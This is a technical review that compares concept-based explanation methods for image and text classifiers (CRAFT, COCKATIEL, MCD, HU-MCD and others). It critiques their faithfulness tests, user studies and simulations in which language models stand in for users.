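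The proof for deletion and insertion uses matroids, structures for which always taking the best available item gives the best overall result. This works here because, with a linear head, removing a concept changes the logit by the same amount regardless of which other concepts are missing. Removing the concepts with the largest positive contributions first therefore gives the lowest possible logit after every step.

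The Sobol index isn't one of the four. Suppose concepts contribute 4, 2, −2 and 0.5 to a logit, which is then 4.5 before the bias. Deleting them from the highest contribution to the lowest leaves 0.5, −1.5, −2 and finally 0. The Sobol index ties the concepts that contribute 2 and −2, and ranks both above the one that contributes 0.5. Even if the 2 is deleted before the −2, the logit goes to 0.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 0. The third value is 0.5 instead of −2 because the Sobol order removes evidence against the class too early.

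If no contribution is negative, squaring the contributions preserves their order, so the Sobol index is also optimal for deletion and insertion. It generally still isn't optimal for μFidelity, because the squares aren't proportional to the contributions.

MCD's local relevance meets both conditions. The proof only requires contributions to be additive, so it works for both subspaces and single directions. But the theorems also hold for randomly chosen concepts, and they are close to true by definition, since at this layer the tests measure the same contributions as the scores. The theorems help an analyst choose a score for a linear head, but not for earlier layers, where contributions depend on one another.

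For the rest of the paper, Fel (CRAFT's first author) and colleagues combine NMF at the penultimate layer with Integrated Gradients instead of the Sobol index. This gives signed contributions to the logit, the same quantity that MCD reports for each input.

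## Tests that remove or add concepts

All three papers test their importance scores with concept deletion, which removes concepts in order of importance. The CRAFT and COCKATIEL papers also use concept insertion, which adds concepts in the same order. Researchers first ran such tests on pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues (ACE) and Zhang and colleagues (ICE) adapted them to concepts.

Suppose three concepts add 3, 2 and 1 to a logit, the bias is zero and the head is linear. Deletion then gives these logits:

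| Concepts removed | Best order | Random order, on average | Reverse order | All three merged into one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

A steep fall means that the top-ranked concepts account for most of the logit. The random order gives a straight line because every concept is equally likely to come first. The last column shows a weakness of the test, because merging everything into one concept gives the steepest curve even though the explanation is then useless.

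Inserting the concepts in the best order gives 0, 3, 5 and 6, which is 6 minus the deletion value at each step. With a linear head and the logit as output, the result of one test determines the result of the other, so passing both is no stronger evidence than passing one.

### Removing coefficients: CRAFT and COCKATIEL

Fel and colleagues ran both tests on a ResNet50V2 in 2022. They rebuilt the activations from the concept bank, removed or added concepts by changing their coefficients, and recorded the logit of the predicted class. They drew 100,000 random ImageNet images for each of five seeds.

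In both tests, ranking the concepts by total Sobol index gave steeper curves than ranking them by TCAV score. This was also true with PCA, ICA or RCA in place of NMF. Each pair of curves uses the same concepts and differs only in their order, so the comparison is well controlled and supports the claim that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV does. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that the scores are more faithful than those of "previous methods", but the tests compared them only with TCAV.

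TCAV is also a weak baseline at the layer just before a linear head, where its scores are only 0 or 1. If the experiment used that layer, TCAV split the concepts into two groups, and the order within each group was arbitrary. Gradient times coefficient, which ranks concepts optimally there, would have been a stronger baseline.

The test works on rebuilt activations, which leave out the residual, so the deletion curve starts at the rebuilt logit instead of the original one. If the head is linear, the curve always ends at the bias, because setting every coefficient to zero makes the activation vector zero. A bank that misses something important can therefore still produce a steep curve. In the completeness section's example, where the bank lost the only evidence against a class, the curve would start at 3 although the network's own logit was 0.

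Jourdan and colleagues ran the same kind of test for COCKATIEL in 2023, with RoBERTa and the IMDB film reviews. They used ten sets of 10,000 reviews and compared the Sobol order with a random order and the reversed Sobol order. The Sobol order did better than the random order and much better than the reversed order. They didn't test any other importance method, such as TCAV.

A random order is a weak baseline. COCKATIEL's head is linear after the factorized layer, so removing concepts in random order lowers the logit linearly on average, and any ranking that removes large positive contributions early will lower it faster. Three of the 20 concepts held nearly all the importance for each class, and a random order removes one of those three first only 15% of the time. The experiment shows that the Sobol ranking is informative, but not that it is better than a simpler score.

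Jourdan and colleagues used ten sets to make their results statistically significant. But IMDB has only 50,000 reviews, so ten sets of 10,000 have to overlap. The spread between the sets also doesn't measure how much the curves would change if someone fine-tuned RoBERTa again.

### Is the test circular?

CRAFT and COCKATIEL delete a concept by multiplying its coefficient by 0, which is the most extreme mask in the Sobol calculation. The test is therefore a special case of the procedure that ranked the concepts. This gives Sobol rankings an advantage in the test over TCAV rankings, which are based on gradients.

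Fel and colleagues could answer that a concept's importance is simply the effect of removing it, so any sound test has to resemble the score. The test is also somewhat informative at earlier layers, because the masks weaken all the concepts at once, and a ranking based on them might not predict what happens when the concepts are removed one by one. A steep curve at such a layer is evidence that the ranking does predict this.

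The score and the test share assumptions because both use the same bank, the same head and a baseline of zero. If zero is the wrong baseline for a concept that appears in every image of a class, both will be wrong in the same way and the curve will stay steep. A more independent test would replace the coefficient with one from another image of the class, or alter the image itself.

At the last layer, the deletion test can't detect badly chosen concepts, since even random directions have an optimal ranking. Running the test on random directions as well would show how much of a curve's steepness comes from the concepts and how much from the ranking.

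Deleting concepts can also produce activations that no real image would, such as one where the concepts for a dog's eyes and nose are at full strength but the concept for its head is absent. As with the Sobol masks, this matters only at earlier layers, where the curve may partly measure how the network reacts to an unfamiliar combination of concepts.

### Removing pixels: MCD

Vielhaben and colleagues avoided part of the circularity in 2023 by removing concepts from the image instead of the activations. Their test, which they call concept flipping, covers ten ImageNet classes and uses the ResNet-50 with improved training:

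1. Assign each part of the image to the concept that is most active there, or to the orthogonal complement.
2. Rank the concepts in that image by their average local relevance within their own regions.
3. Paint over the regions, starting with the most relevant concept, using a standard inpainting algorithm that fills a gap from its surroundings.
4. Run the whole network on the altered image and record whether it still predicts the right class.

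Accuracy was plotted against the share of pixels removed, because some methods produce much larger regions than others. Each version of MCD used enough concepts to reach a completeness score of 0.5. ACE has no scores for single images, so its concepts were ranked by their TCAV scores for the class.

Accuracy fell quickly as concepts were removed for MCD-SSC and MCD-kmeans, the two variants that allow any angle between concepts. It fell faster for MCD-SSC than for MCD-kmeans or ACE. For the two variants with perpendicular concepts, removing the first concept lowered accuracy, but removing more had little further effect.

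Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a method could get the steepest curve by assigning the whole object to a single concept, which would be no more informative than an ordinary heatmap. They therefore want accuracy to fall sharply but over more than one step, and they count the stalled curves as failures. This correction is sensible, but they don't define a measure that combines the two requirements, so readers have to weigh steepness against the number of steps by eye.

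For each method, the researchers removed only as many concepts as the class with the fewest had, so the curves have few steps. MCD-kmeans needed 2.7 concepts per class on average, which means at least one class had no more than two, and the method's curve can have at most two steps. MCD-SSC needed 4.8 on average, so its curve can have at most four. Two steps are not much evidence that MCD-kmeans avoids relying on a single concept.

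The first step of the procedure may also help explain why the perpendicular variants stalled. It assigns each position entirely to the most active concept, even if another is almost as active. In the chain saw example from the section on MCD, the activation vector (2, 3, 1) had a blade component of length 2.83 and a trunk component of length 1.41. That position would be assigned to the blade, and painting over it would remove the trunk as well. A concept that is often second most active never gets its own region, so the test can't measure its effect. ICE/MCD-PCA is especially prone to this problem because it spreads the explanation over about 147 directions.

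However, this rule isn't the only cause of the stall. For the golden retriever photograph mentioned earlier, the relevances were also concentrated in one concept for both perpendicular variants, and relevances don't depend on assigning regions.

The comparison with ACE is less fair because MCD ranked its concepts separately for each image, while ACE used one order for the whole class. The experiment also used the last hidden layer, where TCAV is coarsest. MCD-SSC's lead may come from better concepts, a better ranking or both.

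### What to put in the gap

When a patch covers a concept, the network can react to the patch as well as to the concept's absence. Grey patches, which earlier studies often used, look unlike anything in the training images. Vielhaben and colleagues chose inpainting because it gives more realistic images. They left out the insertion test because it starts with almost the whole image painted over, which their algorithm couldn't have made realistic.

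Grobrugge notes that inpainting may restore the information it was supposed to hide. If a patch of fur lies in the middle of a dog, an algorithm that fills gaps from their surroundings will probably paint in more fur. The prediction would then hardly change, and the fur would seem unimportant. The outline of a gap can also reveal the object, since a grey patch in the exact shape of an aeroplane still contains evidence for "airliner".

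Grobrugge ran both tests for HU-MCD, a modification of MCD published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. HU-MCD uses a segmentation model to cut images along object outlines before it looks for concepts. It hides pixels by passing a mask through the network's layers so that they have little influence, instead of filling the hidden area with a colour.

The tests used 500 images, 50 from each of the ten classes in the MCD paper, and compared HU-MCD with ACE, MCD and a random baseline. Grobrugge removed or added only concepts that appeared in at least 75% of the images. HU-MCD did best in deletion. Its lead over MCD was smaller in insertion, where Grobrugge describes its accuracy as "either superior to or comparable with MCD" and ACE did little better than chance. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no summary figure, such as the area under each curve, so the size of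 HU-MCD's lead is hard to state.

Differences in the number of concepts and in completeness could explain part of that lead. HU-MCD formed an average of 14.4 clusters per class and reached an average completeness score of 0.70. For MCD, Grobrugge used the original settings, which gave 4.8 concepts per class and a score of 0.5. With more and smaller concepts, a method can remove the most influential pixels first.

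The horizontal axis also gives an advantage to methods that outline concepts sharply. One cell of MCD's 7 × 7 grid covers about 2% of the image, so MCD's regions usually include some background around an object. If a van fills 30% of a photograph and MCD has to remove 40% to cover it, MCD's curve falls later than HU-MCD's, even if both methods found the same concept and ranked it equally. HU-MCD's lead is therefore evidence of more precise regions, and only indirectly of better importance scores.

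In the supplement, Grobrugge repeated both tests with two simpler ways of showing a segment to the network. One surrounded the segment with a plain colour, and the other also cropped and enlarged it, as ACE does. The two methods gave similar curves, both worse than those from the mask. The way pixels were hidden therefore changed the result, even though the network and the segments were the same.

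### Why the curves can't be ranked against each other

The four experiments share a name and little else:

| | CRAFT | COCKATIEL | MCD | HU-MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| What the test removes | Coefficients | Coefficients | Image regions | Image regions |
| What it measures | Logit | Logit | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Comparison | TCAV order | Random and reversed orders | ACE and MCD variants | ACE, MCD, random |
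| Tests | Both | Both | Deletion | Both |

Deleting a coefficient removes one concept from the whole image and leaves the others alone. Painting over a region removes everything in it but leaves the concept intact elsewhere. A concept such as "striped texture", spread thinly over the whole image, could therefore matter a great deal in the first test and hardly at all in the second.

Deleting a concept can also affect logits and accuracy differently. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 12 and the deletion doesn't change the runner-up's logit. If the runner-up has a logit of 5, deleting a concept that adds 4 to the correct class's logit lowers that logit by a third but doesn't change the prediction. If the runner-up has 11, deleting a concept that adds only 2 causes an error. A steep accuracy curve may therefore mean that the classes were hard to tell apart.

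Accuracy can stay the same even when deleting a concept changes many predictions. If, out of 100 images, the deletion makes five correct predictions wrong and five wrong ones correct, accuracy is unchanged although ten predictions changed.

### Later comparisons

The most relevant recent test on text is in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces ClassifSAE, a sparse autoencoder for text classifiers, trained together with a small classifier to concentrate the task-relevant concepts in one part of the autoencoder. It compares ClassifSAE with four other methods, including ICA, an ordinary TopK autoencoder and Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP, on seven language models and four datasets.

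Their protocol avoids several of the problems above. It first replaces the activations with their reconstruction and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same, whether or not that prediction is correct. It then removes one concept at a time and measures the change in accuracy, the share of predictions that flip, and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If two probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3.

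Le Bail and colleagues report each measure both over all texts and over only the texts in which the concept is active. If a concept appears in 1% of the texts and removing it always flips the prediction, its flip rate is 1% over all texts and 100% over the texts in which it is active. The curves in the CRAFT, COCKATIEL and MCD papers are averages over many inputs, so a rare but decisive concept would barely affect them. HU-MCD's 75% rule excludes such concepts.

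According to the paper's abstract, ClassifSAE improves both the interpretability of concepts and their causal effect on predictions. The introduction, however, ranks ClassifSAE second on causal effect and describes a trade-off between the two qualities. HI-Concept, the fourth rival method, appears to rank first on causal effect, and its training includes a loss that rewards concepts for changing the output. This is a stronger form of circularity, since a method trained to optimize something close to what the test measures has a good chance of scoring best.

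Le Bail and colleagues cite COCKATIEL but don't include it in their comparison. They take activations from inside the language models, where values can be negative, so COCKATIEL's NMF couldn't have run on them unchanged.

For images, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, criticize CRAFT because the network it explains doesn't use the extracted concepts to make predictions, so CRAFT can only approximate their importance. They built a network that predicts from its concepts. It passes its activations through a sparse autoencoder and computes the logits from the reconstruction alone, so no residual contributes to the prediction. They report that their concept contributions do better than existing approximate importance measures.

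The criticism is fair for CRAFT at earlier layers. Just before a linear head, the contributions and the residual term add up exactly to the logit, so there is little to approximate. FaCT's contributions add up to the logit at any layer, but only because it changes the network. Neither FaCT nor COCKATIEL, which adds a ReLU, can therefore explain a classifier that is already in use.

Contributions that add up exactly still don't have to predict what deletion does. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use layers whose weights depend on the input. In a simple version, the output is

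(w·x) × |cos(w, x)|

where w has length 1 and the cosine measures how closely the input x points in the same direction as w. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, made up of contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Removing the first input leaves (0, 4). The cosine drops to 0.8 and the output to 2.56, so the output falls by 2.44 and not by 1.8. Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions: 1.8 is the input's share of the output as it stands, and 2.44 is the effect of taking that input away.

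None of these comparisons runs CRAFT, COCKATIEL and MCD under one protocol. Grobrugge tested MCD but not CRAFT, and Le Bail and colleagues tested none of the three. CRAFT and MCD could be compared on the same ResNet-50, since both can be applied to its last convolutional block. But if concepts were deleted after that block, the change in output would mostly follow from the algebra of the linear head. A more informative comparison would alter the images, fill the removed areas in the same way for both methods, and give both the same number of concepts and equally sharp regions.

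## Whether people understand and can use the concepts

A concept can be important to a network but meaningless to the person reading the explanation. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's concepts with people in 2022. Jourdan and colleagues didn't test whether COCKATIEL helps people predict a model's behavior, and Grobrugge points out that the MCD paper doesn't measure how understandable its concepts are. Later researchers filled part of this gap by running a user study on MCD and, for text, by using language models in place of users.

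### Predicting the model after studying its explanations

Fel and colleagues used a protocol that some of them had helped design for an earlier benchmark with 1,150 online participants. Each participant looks at five images, each with the model's prediction and an explanation, and then predicts the model's output for seven new images without explanations. Participants can look back at the earlier examples. They do this three times, making 21 predictions in total. The utility score is the group's average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

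In the first of three scenarios, the model distinguishes huskies from wolves and has a bias that participants try to discover. In the second, it classifies leaves by features that are hard to see without training in botany. The third uses two similar ImageNet classes, "kit fox" and "red fox", to test whether people can understand complicated failures. The table gives the utility scores, with group sizes where the paper lists them.

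| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 (32 people) | 1.15 (32) | 0.87 (22) |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 (22) | 1.12 (31) | 0.88 (26) |
| ACE | 1.15 (22) | 1.05 (24) | 0.78 (31) |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the husky scenario, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted the model's output 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those who saw no explanations and 82% for those who saw Grad-CAM, the best heatmap in this scenario. CRAFT did much better than ACE even without its concept attribution maps, which is the fairer comparison because ACE has no such maps. Adding the maps raised average accuracy from 85% to 94%, so seeing where a concept was in the picture seems to have helped.

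On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps is too small to show that concepts help people more. Its users averaged 86.1%, compared with 85.0% for users of SmoothGrad, a gradient heatmap. With 32 people answering 21 questions each, CRAFT's average alone has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, even if all the answers were independent. The paper's abstract says that CRAFT brings a significant improvement in two of the three scenarios, which is plausible if the comparison is with people who had no explanations.

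In the fox scenario, CRAFT's users were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people without explanations. All three concept conditions scored below all six heatmaps, and no heatmap did better than having no explanation. Fel and colleagues conclude only that more work is needed. Concepts may have done poorly because the two kinds of fox have the same visible parts, so the concepts for both classes would look much alike to someone trying to tell the predictions apart.

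Scores are not directly comparable between scenarios, because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without explanations. The maximum is about 1.62 for huskies and 1.33 for leaves. CRAFT closed roughly 86% of the gap to perfect prediction for huskies and 44% for leaves.

The three husky groups add up to 76 participants, but the paper gives a total of 84. It lists participants only for CRAFT, CRAFT without heatmaps, and ACE, so the scores for heatmaps and for no explanation probably come from the earlier benchmark. If so, participants weren't randomly assigned to CRAFT or Grad-CAM, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. However, Fel and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk and applied the same screening as the benchmark, which included a practice session, a quiz and attention checks. A difference in recruitment is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap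 on huskies, but it could easily explain the one-point gap on leaves.

### Finding the odd crop out

A separate experiment tested CRAFT's recursive decomposition, which splits a broad concept into sub-concepts at an earlier layer. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 36 who worked in machine learning and 37 who had no expertise in it. Fel and colleagues showed them five image crops at a time, four from one concept and one from a different concept in the same class, and asked them to find the intruder. Every participant did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

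| | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| p-value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Sub-concept preferred | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Lay people and experts both did far better than chance, so CRAFT's concepts are visually coherent even before they are split. Splitting them helped a little, but the improvement was statistically significant only for lay people. The gains were similar in the two groups (4.6 and 5.9 points), so it would be wrong to infer that experts don't benefit. Combining the p-values from the two independent groups by Stouffer's method gives about 0.02.

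The last row comes from another task, in which participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups of images it fitted better. They chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sub-concept is a narrower group that already contains the crop. Sorting the parent concept's crops by colour would probably also produce groups that people preferred. Comparing the sub-concepts with such a simple split would have shown how much the earlier layer contributes.

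Neither task involves the model's predictions. In the sanity check with random weights, CRAFT grouped crops mainly by colour, and people could probably find intruders in those groups too. The intruder test can therefore help detect incoherent concepts, but a high score is only weak evidence that the network relies on a concept.

### HU-MCD: the same subspaces, found from segments

Grobrugge's HU-MCD (Human-Understandable MCD) is meant to address the complaint that MCD's concepts are hard to understand. MCD works on a coarse grid, so its maps are blocky and often cut across object boundaries. HU-MCD instead looks for concepts in segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network trained on human annotations to outline objects and their parts.

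1. SAM cuts 400 training images of a class into segments. HU-MCD uses the finest division available and ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the image.
2. The encoder processes each segment separately. A mask accompanies the image through the network's layers, and the layers discard values that depend only on hidden pixels.
3. Sparse subspace clustering sorts the resulting activation vectors into groups. The number of groups equals the average number of segments per image.
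4. PCA turns each group into a subspace, and the orthogonal complement covers the rest, as in MCD.

The masking in step 2 replaces ACE's grey filling, but it required some compromises. The usual version pads the edge of a segment with averages of nearby pixels, which could turn a small, neatly outlined tyre into a uniform patch. Grobrugge therefore applies the first layer to the whole image and masks only afterwards, so a narrow band around the segment affects its activations. HU-MCD also shrinks the visible area of segments larger than a quarter of the image, because a segment containing only sky could otherwise reveal the aeroplane cut out of it.

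HU-MCD keeps the completeness relation because segmentation changes only which subspaces the method finds, not how it splits an activation vector among them.

HU-MCD calculates relevance for one segment at a time, so the contributions and the bias add up to the network's logit for that segment alone. The segment logits need not add up to the photograph's logit, because each comes from a separate run through non-linear layers. To divide the photograph's logit among the concepts, an analyst would have to apply the same subspaces to the activations of the unmasked image, as MCD does.

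HU-MCD's completeness scores for the ten classes range from 0.65 for "airliner", with 11 clusters, to 0.79 for "police van", with 20, according to Grobrugge's supplement. These scores are higher than MCD's usual 0.5, but HU-MCD also uses more concepts, and adding a concept can never lower the score, so the higher scores are not evidence of better concepts. Even at these scores, the complement can contribute up to 46% of the product |v|·|a⊥| for police vans and 59% for airliners.

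### The user study against ACE and MCD

Grobrugge recruited participants on Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and 41 people completed the survey. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten example images. Participants chose the concept that best matched the highlighted region, marked which of the five they found recognisable, and described those in one or two words.

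Each participant answered 15 questions, covering five classes with each of the three methods. This gave 205 answers per method, and the reported accuracies correspond to 144 correct answers for HU-MCD, 88 for ACE and 64 for MCD.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable, with a description unique within the question | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
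| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The last two rows use word vectors to compare the meanings of the participants' words, and higher numbers mean closer meanings. For MCD, two people's descriptions of the same concept were hardly more alike than descriptions of different concepts. This fits Grobrugge's explanation for the gap between MCD's first two rows, that MCD found several similar concepts in each class. A participant might recognise "part of a car" in all five concepts but not know which one a highlighted bonnet belongs to.

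HU-MCD was better than both ACE and MCD on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Despite its grey-filled segments, ACE was also significantly better than MCD at matching (p = 0.029), though not on the share of recognisable concepts. MCD's results are a serious concern for anyone who plans to show its output to non-specialists.

It is less clear how much of the lead comes from better concepts. A region that follows the outline of a wheel is easier to identify than a blurred patch covering half a wheel and some road, even if both come from the same subspace. Showing MCD's concepts through SAM's segments would have separated the quality of the concepts from the quality of their visualization. The study also required at least five concepts per class from MCD, although MCD's original settings gave 4.8 on average, and requiring an extra concept may have made its concepts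 more alike.

Participants could choose up to three concepts, or none. The paper doesn't explain how it scored answers with more than one concept, which matters because someone who picked three at random would include the right one 60% of the time. The study took 20% as chance level and excluded everyone who scored below that. However, these rules were the same for all three methods and every participant saw all three, so they probably don't account for the difference of nearly 40 points between HU-MCD and MCD.

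The task tests visual matching. A participant can do well without learning anything about when the network predicts "police van", which is what CRAFT's users had to learn. This study didn't include CRAFT, and CRAFT's study didn't include MCD. Both included ACE, but the tasks were too different to use ACE to compare the two methods indirectly.

### Do human-friendly segments cost faithfulness?

Vielhaben and colleagues had warned that pushing an explanation towards familiar concepts could make a network look more understandable than it is. They also criticized ACE for segmenting images independently of the model being explained. HU-MCD returns to this kind of segmentation, using a separate network trained on outlines drawn by people.

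Grobrugge replies that SAM only supplies candidate segments, and that their grouping depends on how the classifier represents them. Grobrugge adds that the complement captures whatever the concepts miss and that the masking avoids misleading colours and shapes. HU-MCD also did better than MCD in deletion and, by a smaller margin, in insertion.

This answers only part of the warning. The completeness relation holds for arbitrary subspaces, so it can't show that the network divides its evidence the way SAM divides a photograph. The deletion results show that the highlighted regions matter, but the network could still be using something in them that no participant would think of. Some evidence also never becomes a candidate. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, the 1% limit excludes anything smaller than about 22 × 22 pixels, such as a small watermark. An arrangement like windows above wheels is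 also excluded if SAM puts the windows and the wheels in separate segments.

Familiar concepts can expose a bias in a classifier. For the class "tailed frog", one of HU-MCD's concepts was human hands, presumably because people hold frogs up to photograph them. MCD's blocky maps might have made this harder for an auditor to notice.

Grobrugge concedes that some concepts may be incoherent, either because of errors in segmentation and clustering or because the model's measure of similarity differs from people's, but says the user study shows such cases are infrequent. That seems too optimistic, because participants didn't mark about a third of HU-MCD's concepts as recognisable. If that difference in similarity explains some of these, they are the concepts Vielhaben and colleagues were worried about losing.

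Whether HU-MCD's segments leave out something the network uses could be tested by comparing HU-MCD with MCD on the same network, using the same number of dimensions. If the complement contributed more to real logits under HU-MCD, the segments would be leaving something out. Until someone makes that comparison, it would be sensible to use HU-MCD's concepts for communication and to check the complement before drawing conclusions about what the network ignores.

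### Language models in place of users

Experiments with people are expensive, so in *ConSim* (2025) Poché and colleagues used a language model, the simulator, in place of human users. The simulator first receives a description of the classification task, with or without a list of important concepts for each class. It may then receive 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier got half of all the selected texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score about 50%.

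The paper claims that nobody had applied simulatability to concept explanations before, but CRAFT's utility experiment had already done so with people. What was new was the scale. Poché and colleagues ran more than 20,000 settings with GPT-4o-mini, for a total of about $7. They compared five ways of finding concepts in text classifiers, and added two baselines, one that treats each neuron as a concept and one without explanations. The overall ranking was:

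1. NMF
2. Sparse autoencoders and ICA, tied
4. Single neurons
5. No explanation
6. PCA
7. Singular value decomposition

NMF also came first when two Gemini models were the simulators. This is encouraging for COCKATIEL, although the experiment tested only its factorization step. Poché and colleagues found one set of concepts for all classes and scored them by gradient times coefficient instead of Sobol indices. They described each concept with the five words that activated it most, whereas COCKATIEL highlights words in excerpts.

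The ranking also shows only how often a method won, not by how much. NMF could run only on the two classifiers with an added ReLU, and single neurons ranked above NMF on one of these, a DistilBERT model. The difference between NMF and single neurons wasn't statistically significant for every simulator. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the added ReLU, which COCKATIEL also needs, rather than from factorizing the activations.

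A bigger problem is that, in Poché and colleagues' tests, explanations made no detectable difference when the prompts included the real class names. They helped only when labels such as "surgeon" were replaced with "Class_0", so that the simulator had to work out what each class meant.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché and a partly different team examined both conditions and repeated the experiment with newer simulators and with semi-NMF in place of NMF. The broad ranking held up, with sparse autoencoders, ICA and semi-NMF again doing better than no explanation, and PCA and singular value decomposition again near the bottom.

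With real class names, however, the simulators mostly seemed to classify the texts themselves. On several datasets they scored above 70% after reading only the task description and the class names, which means they shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its predictions. Telling them explicitly to imitate another classifier generally made their scores worse.

The content of an explanation could make little difference to the score. In one comparison, the classifier used biographies to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. A sparse autoencoder described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 71.2% on these three professions. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such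 as anger and annoyance, where the simulator was less reliable on its own.

Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless method whose concepts are the class names, and it beat all the others. Its explanation for "Class_0" might be the concept "surgeon", which reveals the hidden label but nothing about how the classifier works.

The result casts doubt on NMF's first place in *ConSim*. In a sample prompt from Poché and colleagues, one NMF concept has the words "attorney" and "lawyer", and another has "nurse" and "nursing". Both "attorney" and "nurse" are classes, so NMF may have ranked first partly because its concepts came close to naming the classes. Such concepts can still describe the classifier accurately, but the test can't distinguish an accurate description from a leaked label.

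The 2026 simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't use step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations. Poché and colleagues also acknowledged in *ConSim* that there is no proof people would rank the methods in the same order.

People can take the first shortcut too, since someone who can tell a wolf from a husky will often agree with a competent classifier without understanding it. CRAFT's experiment corrects for this by dividing participants' accuracy by that of people who saw no explanations. In the husky scenario, people without explanations reached only 62%, so prior knowledge can't account for the 94% reached by those who saw CRAFT's explanations.
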